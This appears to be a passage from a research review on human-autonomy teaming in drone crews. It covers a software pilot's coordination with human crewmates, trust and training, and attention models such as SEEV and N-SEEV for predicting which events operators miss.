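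The software took the pilot's place and communicated by text. The US Air Force Research Laboratory built it on ACT-R, a computer model of how people think, and gave it about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It still had trouble understanding the different ways people wrote, so the researchers gave its human crewmates a template for their messages.

The main experiment had 30 crews, ten with each of three kinds of pilot: the software, a person as inexperienced as the rest of the crew, and a trained experimenter who asked for and passed on information at the right times. Each crew flew five missions.

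| Average result | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Experimenter as pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score (maximum 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (maximum 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target (maximum 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of coordination (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |

*Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) found no statistically significant difference in mission score between the software and novice crews. It therefore describes the two groups' performance over a whole mission as equal, but says the software crews were less efficient at each target. Crews with the experimenter did best on every measure.

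"Equal" slightly overstates the software's performance. It stopped responding in four of its 50 missions, and the researchers replaced the missing scores with statistical estimates. Counting those missions as zero would lower the software crews' average to about 270, still slightly above the novices'. But a pilot that stopped responding this often would be unacceptable on a real aircraft.

Flying skill was probably not the software's main weakness. In 120 test runs with simple computer programs in the other two seats, it had scored 889, well above the novice pilots' average. With people in those seats, it scored only 608.

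The messages show part of what went wrong. The software crews gave an average of 15 updates on their own status, compared with 19 in the novice crews and 26 in the experimenter's, and they repeated requests more often. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the software crews relied more on asking for information than on volunteering it. Their counts don't fully support this, because the software crews also asked about each other's status less than half as often as the novice crews did in the first mission. They seem to have both volunteered and asked for less information.

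This software predates today's language models. A current model would probably understand ordinary messages, even with typing errors, so its crewmates wouldn't need a template. It would still have to work out that the photographer will need the aircraft's height in 20 seconds and provide it before then, which good language skills make possible but don't ensure.

Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019), in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, also studied the rhythm of the messages by recording who sent one in each minute and measuring how often the same sequences recurred. A pattern that never repeats scores 0%, and one that always repeats scores 100%. Of three example crews, the one with the software scored 52%, the one with a novice 34% and the one with the experimenter 47%. Demir and colleagues argue that crews do best with a moderately stable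 pattern, because crews with a rigid pattern can't adapt and those with a loose one are unreliable.

The experimenter's crews also had a more skilled pilot, so good coordination may have caused their rhythm rather than the reverse. Josten's test ignores the content of the messages, so a crew that exchanged greetings every two minutes would look well organised even if its members did no thinking together.

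### Recovering from failures

In the main experiment, crews also faced surprises, such as a new target appearing mid-mission. The odds of handling one successfully (successes divided by failures) were about four times as high for the experimenter's crews as for the novice crews, and about seven times as high as for the software crews. The novice and software crews did not differ reliably.

Demir and colleagues describe a later experiment with more serious failures, in which twenty crews flew ten missions each. An experimenter secretly played the software pilot, which let the researchers decide when it would fail. In some failures, a screen lost information. In others, the pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what the crew needed. In the last mission, a simulated cyber-attack made the pilot fly towards a known threat while reporting a different destination.

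As crews gained experience, they overcame more of the screen failures but fewer of the pilot's mistakes. They handled the cyber-attack badly. A blank screen is easy to notice, and another crew member may have the missing information. When the pilot reports the wrong destination, the report gives the crew a reason not to check. To catch the mistake, someone has to compare the report with the aircraft's actual position.

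Loss of trust may help explain why crews got worse at dealing with the pilot's mistakes. *Trust and Team Performance in Human–Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2021) used the same simulator and found that trust in the supposed software fell over time and was lowest in the crews that performed worst. Crews with little trust may have stopped trying to work with the pilot, but poor results may also have lowered their trust.

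Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, tried to prevent this with training. They divided 30 crews, again with an experimenter playing the software, into three groups:

- Coordination training: during one practice mission, the pilot sent and requested information earlier than usual, to encourage the others to do the same.
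- Calibration training: the practice mission showed the pilot's limits and encouraged people to keep trying when it made mistakes.
- Ordinary training, for comparison.

Crews with coordination training sent more information for each request they received, photographed targets faster and overcame more of the pilot's mistakes. Calibration training kept trust steadier but did not improve performance. Johnson and colleagues had expected coordination training to help with equipment failures, so the benefit for the pilot's mistakes was somewhat surprising. It suggests that people can learn good habits from a machine's behaviour without explicit instruction in teamwork.

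The benefit of practice lasted after the pilot went back to its usual behaviour, and either theory of coordination could explain why. The crew may have kept a better pattern of communication, as interactive team cognition would predict. Or the practice may have improved their mental model by teaching them what information the pilot needed. Testing the crew's knowledge just before and after the practice mission would help to show which explanation is right.

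To measure how quickly crews adapt to a failure, and not only whether they overcome it, Grimm, Gorman and colleagues, in *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, tracked 39 signals every second from the crew's messages, the controls and the aircraft. They measured how long the pattern of signals took to change after a failure and then settle again. In two experiments, this timing was consistently related to how efficiently crews photographed targets and how well they recovered, but less consistently to whole-mission scores.

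Recovery is hard to define, as the score used by Grimm and colleagues shows. They take a crew's efficiency on the target after the failure and subtract its efficiency during the failure. A crew that drops to 600 and returns to 900 scores 300, while a crew that stays at 900 throughout scores 0, the same as one that stays at 300. They acknowledge this ambiguity. The score is useful only alongside the efficiency figures.

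### Is the machine a teammate?

Researchers often call such software a teammate. Johnson and colleagues use the term for an agent that has its own role and depends on the other team members as they depend on it. They contrast this with supervisory control.

One argument for calling the software a team member is that it leads designers to ask better questions. Designers who think of the software as a tool may be satisfied if it follows instructions, while those who think of it as a team member will also ask what it should tell the others, and when. The software pilot, for example, flew well with programs but badly with people. Demir and colleagues say that it had no concept of teamwork and little understanding of the other members' tasks.

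Critics think the word "teammate" implies more than machines can offer. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that robots lacked the humanlike mental models and sense of self that people expect of teammates, and that human teams might reject them as untrustworthy. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers to call machines powerful tools under human control, partly because this keeps responsibility with people. An operator who regards the search software as a colleague may assume that it will flag anything odd, but it can only report what its designers planned for.

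The word may also affect whom people blame. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* states its finding in its title, and argues that human-machine teams will need rules on sharing accountability for failures. But blaming software achieves little unless someone is responsible for fixing it.

Some evidence suggests that people's beliefs about a crew member change how they treat it. In Cooke and colleagues' second experiment, every pilot was human, but the researchers told half of the crews that their pilot was software. Those crews liked the pilot more and reported less workload by the last mission. Demir and colleagues add that these crews planned less and processed targets less efficiently. The deception may not have worked well, because 90% of the people in those crews said afterwards that they had suspected the pilot was human. However, the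 question may have prompted some of them to say this.

That experiment compared a supposed machine with a person, and *Teammates Instead of Tools* varied how much several simulated drones could do without their human partner. Despite the second paper's title, neither compared a machine called a teammate with the same machine called a tool. In the drone study, people had less stress and workload at the two higher levels of autonomy and performed better overall. Their trust did not differ significantly between levels. But when the drones acted unless the person vetoed them, people tended to become complacent about mistakes, so thinking of the drones as teammates evidently didn't make people check them carefully enough.

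Researchers also apply the word "team" to very different systems. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review of the debate, includes the IMPACT station, where the operator is clearly in charge. In Cooke's crew, by contrast, the pilot negotiates with the photographer. Advice that suits one system may not suit the other. Negotiating over every route, for example, would slow down an operator with a dozen vehicles.

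The dispute matters less for designers than for operators. Whatever the software is called, a designer can require it to report a low battery before the operator asks, show what it will do next and accept corrections. These requirements cover most of what is useful in comparing it to a human colleague. The word is more likely to mislead operators, because they may have to guess what the software will detect. In the walker search, it would be safer to tell them that the software marks shapes in the video, misses about one person in ten and has no information from the rescue team's radio calls.

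## How well can an operator's performance be predicted?

Operators who know that the software misses one person in ten still have to look at the unmarked video at the right moment. A complete theory of the job would predict who notices which event and how quickly, for a given display and number of vehicles. Existing theories cover parts of this. FORT predicts how much a misaligned picture impairs performance, fan-out estimates how many vehicles one person has time for, and awareness scores correlate weakly with performance. None of them predicts whether the operator in the walker search will see a warning about aircraft A within ten seconds.

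### Predicting where people look

The SEEV model, in development since 2001, tries to answer that kind of question. Its name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, give the formula:

chance of looking at a place = s × salience − ef × effort + ex × expectancy + v × value.

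The letters s, ef, ex and v are weights, which set how much each term counts. Gore and colleagues set the terms like this:

- Salience is how strongly an event attracts the eye, from 1 for a change with no increase in brightness to 4 for something that flashes.
- Effort is the angle the operator's gaze has to move, divided by 90 degrees, with a maximum of 1.
- Expectancy is how often something changes there. A pilot in turbulence checks the horizon indicator often, but seldom checks the altimeter during a steady descent.
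- Value is the importance of each of the operator's tasks multiplied by how relevant the place is to that task, added up over all the tasks.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The operator is looking at the map and may look next at C's panel, 18 degrees away, or A's panel, 45 degrees away. Finding the walker has an importance of 0.7 and keeping the aircraft safe 0.3. C is searching, so its panel has a relevance of 0.8 to finding the walker and 0.2 to safety. A is flying home on a low battery, so its panel has a relevance of 0.2 to finding the walker and 0.8 to safety. The value of C's panel is therefore 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. The weights are 0.25 for salience, 0.5 for effort, and 1 each for expectancy and value.

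| | C's panel | A's panel |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | 0 | 0 |
| Effort | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Expectancy | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Value | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Score | 1.32 | 0.33 |

If these are the only two choices, the operator looks at C next 80% of the time and at A 20%. Moving A's panel as close as C's would raise A's share to 27%. A flashing warning with a salience of 4 would add a point to A's score and raise its share to about half. Different weights would change all these figures, so a designer needs weights checked against real eye movements.

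The example also shows a danger in how people allocate attention. A's battery drains at a steady rate, so the operator has little reason to expect a change and rarely looks, even though the reading becomes more important every minute. A warning that flashes near the limit would compensate.

### Predicting what they miss

*Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) tested N-SEEV, an extension of SEEV in which the N stands for noticing. A simulated eye moves around a cockpit twice a second, following SEEV, and at some point an event appears. If the eye doesn't reach the event within 7.5 seconds, the model counts it as missed. Repeating this 1,000 times gives a predicted miss rate.

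In a simplified version, the eye gets 15 looks in 7.5 seconds, and each look is independent of the last. Then

chance of missing the event = (1 − the place's share of looks)¹⁵.

A place that gets 20% of an operator's looks has a 3.5% chance of being missed, while one that gets 5% has a 46% chance. Small errors in predicting where people look can therefore cause large errors in predicting what they miss. These figures also assume that looks are independent, but real looks aren't, because an operator may study C's video for ten seconds without looking away.

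SEEV predicts scanning well. According to Wickens and colleagues, it accounted for more than 90% of the variation in how pilots divided their looking time in three studies of light aircraft, and 75% in a Boeing 747 simulator. N-SEEV's predictions also correlated above 0.95 with how often and how fast people noticed changes in an earlier experiment. That correlation is weaker evidence of predictive accuracy, because the researchers had used the same experiment to choose the scanning speed and the 7.5-second limit.

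They then compared the model with results from 25 flight-simulator studies of unexpected events, such as another aircraft on the runway. Pilots missed 32% of these events on average. The comparison covered three pairs of conditions, one of which concerned a "highway in the sky", a cockpit display that draws the planned path in 3D.

| Comparison | Missed in the harder condition | Missed in the easier condition |
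|---|---|---|
| Later surprises, inside the cockpit or outside the window | 41% | 23% |
| Events outside, first surprise or later ones | 50% | 23% |
| First surprises outside, with or without the highway display | 55% | 33% |

The model correctly predicted which condition was harder in every pair, and all six predictions were within 14 percentage points of the observed rates. The correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.73. These results are encouraging, but six points are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. Even if the points were independent, its plausible range would be about −0.2 to 0.97. They aren't fully independent, because the 23% for later events outside appears in two of the pairs.

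It's also unclear how far this was a prediction, because Wickens and colleagues write that they kept the settings from their earlier work but justify the 7.5-second limit partly on the grounds that it gave the best correlation with these 25 studies. The model is good enough for a designer to judge which of two layouts will cause more misses. Its exact percentages deserve less trust, including its forecast that pilots monitoring a traffic display while dealing with an engine failure will miss the first unexpected event outside the cockpit 83% of the time.

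All this evidence comes from pilots in cockpits. An operator with four video feeds has more places to look, and each feed has its own rate of events. Someone would have to measure those rates before using the model for the walker search.

N-SEEV also doesn't model what happens after the operator notices something. In his review of display biases, Wickens argues that models of pilots need a separate component for errors in judging where things are and where they are going. For example, people judging how soon an object will arrive give too much weight to its distance and too little to its speed. Suppose one helicopter is 300 m from aircraft B and closing at 10 m/s, while another is 500 m away and closing at 25 m/s. The first will arrive in 30 seconds and the second in 20. An operator who notices both in time could still mistakenly deal with the nearer one first.

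Such models are hard to combine. Small and colleagues added N-SEEV to software that estimates when a pilot is disoriented. In the same project, they tried to merge two models of how people sense their own orientation. After four years, they concluded that they could not fully merge them, because the models rested on different ideas and needed different data. They also kept FORT separate because it is a tool for designers and does not cover the sense of balance.

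### Simulating the whole operator

SEEV predicts only where people look. A task-network model simulates a whole job from a list of its steps, their order and how much work each one takes. NASA's MIDAS is a program of this kind, with a simulated person who sees, remembers, decides and acts in a virtual cockpit. It produces timelines and estimates of workload and situation awareness, so a designer can compare workstations before building one.

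MIDAS originally took its eye movements from a table that an experienced airline pilot helped write. In one model, the captain had a 90% chance of looking through the left front window during landing and a 50% chance as the aircraft slowed on the runway. Such a table can reproduce a known pattern but can't predict how a new display will change it. Gore and colleagues therefore added SEEV, which calculates these chances from the layout and the tasks, to MIDAS. They describe how the combination works but don't compare its output with new measurements of people.

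Cognitive architectures such as ACT-R simulate thinking in more detail. The software pilot in Cooke and colleagues' drone crews, which was based on ACT-R, did much worse with human crewmates than with simple programs as crewmates. A simulated operator's success in a simulated team may therefore not predict how a real team will work. More detailed models also have more settings that a researcher can adjust until the model fits the data.

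A model related to SEEV shows how much such adjustments can matter. In *Visual attention allocation between robotic arm and environmental process control*, Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues had more than 50 people look after a spacecraft's air supply while moving a robotic arm. In the last session, an aid that had until then diagnosed every fault in the air system failed without warning. People whose robotic arm was on autopilot spent 73% of their time looking at the air system during a fault with the aid, and 83% without it.

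The researchers' model, STOM, predicts which task an overloaded person will attend to from how interesting, salient, difficult and important each task is. It accounted for 96% of the variation in attention across eight conditions. However, the original model was based on the assumption that people avoid difficult tasks. In this experiment, difficult tasks held people's attention for longer, so the researchers reversed the sign of difficulty in the model after seeing the data. They also left out importance, which could hardly have made a difference because they had told everyone that the two tasks were equally important.

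The 96% therefore shows that the model can describe these results, which is much easier than predicting them. If the effect of difficulty is real, an operator in the walker search who is absorbed in a hard judgement about C's video may stay with it when A needs help more urgently.

### How much depends on the person?

These models mostly simulate an average operator. Wright and colleagues, who tested the RoboLeader convoy software, also measured how much results depended on the individual operator. They report partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor accounts for after the analysis sets aside the other factors. A value of 0 means no effect.

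| Factor | Measure | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|
| Level of automation | Workload | 0.646 |
| Level of automation | Targets found | 0.417 |
| Spatial orientation combined with level of automation | Awareness | 0.233 |
| Spatial orientation combined with level of automation | Targets found | 0.230 |
| Frequent play of action video games | Awareness | 0.139 |
| Score on comparing rotated cubes | Targets found | 0.010 |
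| Self-rated control of attention | Workload | 0.003 |

The figures for spatial orientation measure how much the effect of automation differed between people with high and low orientation scores, so they don't mean that orientation skill alone explained 23% of the results. Everyone also tried all three levels of automation, which gives the automation figures an advantage by removing stable differences between people from the comparison.

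All these estimates are rough because they come from only 30 people. The gaming result compares 13 frequent players of action games with 17 others, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 40%. Wright and colleagues also tested several traits against several measures, so some of the larger figures may be due to chance. Rejecting an applicant based on these figures would be risky.

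Other experiments link performance to both spatial ability and gaming experience. In Keebler, Ososky and colleagues' *Some Good and Bad with Spatial Ability in Three Person Teams*, each of 22 teams had a leader, an aircraft operator and a ground vehicle operator. Teams did better at reconnaissance when the two operators had more spatial ability. *Video Game Experience And Gender As Predictors Of Performance And Stress* tested 101 people at a simulated station for controlling several aircraft and found that gaming expertise correlated with performance on a demanding surveillance task.

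It isn't clear why gaming is associated with better performance. Schuster, Fincannon and colleagues, in *The Role of Spatial Ability in the Relationship Between Video Game Experience*, suggest that games may improve the spatial skills that route planning needs. But people with good spatial skills may simply enjoy games more. To separate these explanations, researchers could randomly assign some non-players to practise a game for some weeks, then compare their spatial skills with those of the other non-players. If games do build these skills, an employer could train operators instead of selecting people who already play.

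The best choice of operator may also depend on the software. In *Automation Reliability And Other Contextual Factors In Multi-Uav Operator Selection*, Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2016) found that the link between personality and performance changed with the reliability of the automation. People with more gaming expertise relied less on an unreliable aid, which is usually sensible. Lin and colleagues found that distress was the most robust predictor.

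Wohleber, Matthews and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation Dependence in Operation of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Systems*, also found that people's state, but not their personality, predicted performance. The two papers share authors and a similar design, so they may not be independent evidence. Distress would also be difficult to use for selecting operators. Wohleber and colleagues measured it both before training and after the task, and people may feel distressed afterwards because the task went badly.

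A short test of attention may be more practical than asking people to rate their own attention. Coyne and colleagues report that tests that each took under three minutes correlated with the grades of students training as US Navy air traffic controllers. Course grades are closer to the job than a laboratory score, but they don't show how someone will perform at the end of a long watch.

### From a laboratory session to a real shift

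The experiment by Wohleber and colleagues comes closer to a real watch than most. For two hours, 131 psychology students supervised four simulated aircraft, with about two tasks a minute in total. In the harder surveillance task, they checked whether software had marked the enemy tanks and not the friendly ones. The software was right 60% of the time for one group and 86.7% for the other.

Accuracy on this task fell over the two hours, especially with the less reliable software. People also accepted the software's advice less often as time went on, although one theory of fatigue predicts that tired people will rely on it more. The decline in vigilance that psychologists find with simple displays can therefore also occur in a job with several aircraft and tasks.

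Researchers still dispute whether this decline occurs in real control stations. Wohleber and colleagues cite observations that people who monitor for a living often get breaks, which may restore their attention. Peter Hancock has argued that typical laboratory displays cause the decline by boring people and giving them no control. The psychologist Joel Warm expected the decline to become more common at work, because automation turns more and more jobs into monitoring.

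Two earlier experiments favour Hancock's explanation, at least for short sessions. In the first, people became worse at detecting threats to a simulated aircraft during a task of about 32 minutes. In the second, they could destroy each threat with the mouse after detecting it, and the decline disappeared. Operators in the walker search might therefore stay more alert if they sent aircraft for a closer look themselves than if the software did so without asking.

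Students and professionals may also look in different places. In SEEV's terms, experience teaches people how often each thing changes and how much it matters, so an experienced operator may check A's battery when a student would not. A researcher could account for some of this difference by giving the model event rates from the real job instead of the experiment.

Event rates matter because faults are so much more common in experiments. In the 25 flight studies, pilots missed 50% of events outside the window when these were the first surprise, and 23% of later ones. An experiment that gives each person one first surprise and nine later ones would report an average miss rate of

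(0.50 + 9 × 0.23) ÷ 10 = 26%.

An operator who meets a fault once a year is like a pilot facing a first surprise, so the relevant miss rate may be closer to 50%. Two facts weaken this argument. Pilots missed 41% of events inside the cockpit whether or not the event was the first surprise, and more of the studies of first surprises outside the cockpit used the distracting highway display.

Accident records are of limited use for testing the model. Wickens and colleagues had hoped to include them, but found that pilots in nearly all the relevant accidents eventually noticed the problem, and flight recorders seldom show when. A "miss" in the model may therefore correspond to a late discovery in real life. The delay can still be decisive, as it was at Nogales.

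Results can also change when a real vehicle replaces a simulated one, as Nielsen and colleagues showed in tests of driving by video alone. Researchers could collect better field data from remote control stations, because it is easier to record an operator's eyes and screens in a room on the ground than in a cockpit. Months of such recordings would show how operators look for faults during ordinary work, without scripted faults.

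### Testing the factors together

Designers choose the viewpoint, number of vehicles and level of automation for the same workstation, but researchers have mostly studied these factors in separate experiments. Chen and colleagues list viewpoint, number of robots and communication with teammates as factors that researchers typically vary in navigation tasks.

Experiments on faulty automation tend to vary another factor too. In *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control*, people supervised four ground robots with software that either missed problems or raised false alarms and was right 60% or 90% of the time, in scenes of different visual density. Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, combined imperfect automation with an alarm list that showed either one alarm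 at a time or all of them. Neither experiment was about viewpoint. An experiment that varied viewpoint, number of vehicles and automation failure together may exist and would be easy to overlook, since Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski consider two of the broader reviews of this research, from 2009 and 2013, outdated.

Without such an experiment, it is hard to tell why an operator fails to correct a fault. Suppose the route planner silently sends aircraft B into the wrong valley, and the operator does nothing. There are at least four explanations, and each calls for a different remedy:

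| Explanation | What recordings and questions would show | What should make it more common |
|---|---|---|
| The operator didn't look | No look at B's panel or map symbol | More aircraft, or a panel far from the main task |
| The operator misread the direction | A look at B, but a wrong answer about where it is heading | A picture out of line with the map |
| The operator didn't know the plan | A right answer about B's heading, but a wrong one about where it should go | Software that chooses routes without asking |
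| The operator was too busy | Right answers to both questions, while dealing with another aircraft | More aircraft |

To separate them, researchers could divide people into eight groups, one for each combination of three or six aircraft, a map or tethered views filling most of the screen, and software that either asks before changing a route or changes it by itself. After an hour or more without faults, the planner would send one aircraft the wrong way. An eye tracker would record where people looked. When a person gave their first correction, or after two minutes without one, the researchers would freeze the simulation and ask where the aircraft was heading and where it should have been going.

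Each person could face only one such failure, because a second would no longer be a surprise, so the experiment would need many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one for the highway display (55% against 33%), researchers would need about 76 people in each group. The same 152 people could be used to compare viewpoints, fleet sizes and kinds of automation, because half of them would have each option. Testing whether one factor changes the effect of another, such as whether the tethered view helps only with six aircraft, would take about four times as many people for a difference of the same size.

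Few organisations could spare 600 professional operators. Researchers could realistically run the whole experiment with trained students, then repeat the two or three most informative conditions with professionals. They should also publish N-SEEV's predicted miss rate for each group before the first session, with the 7.5-second limit and every weight already fixed.
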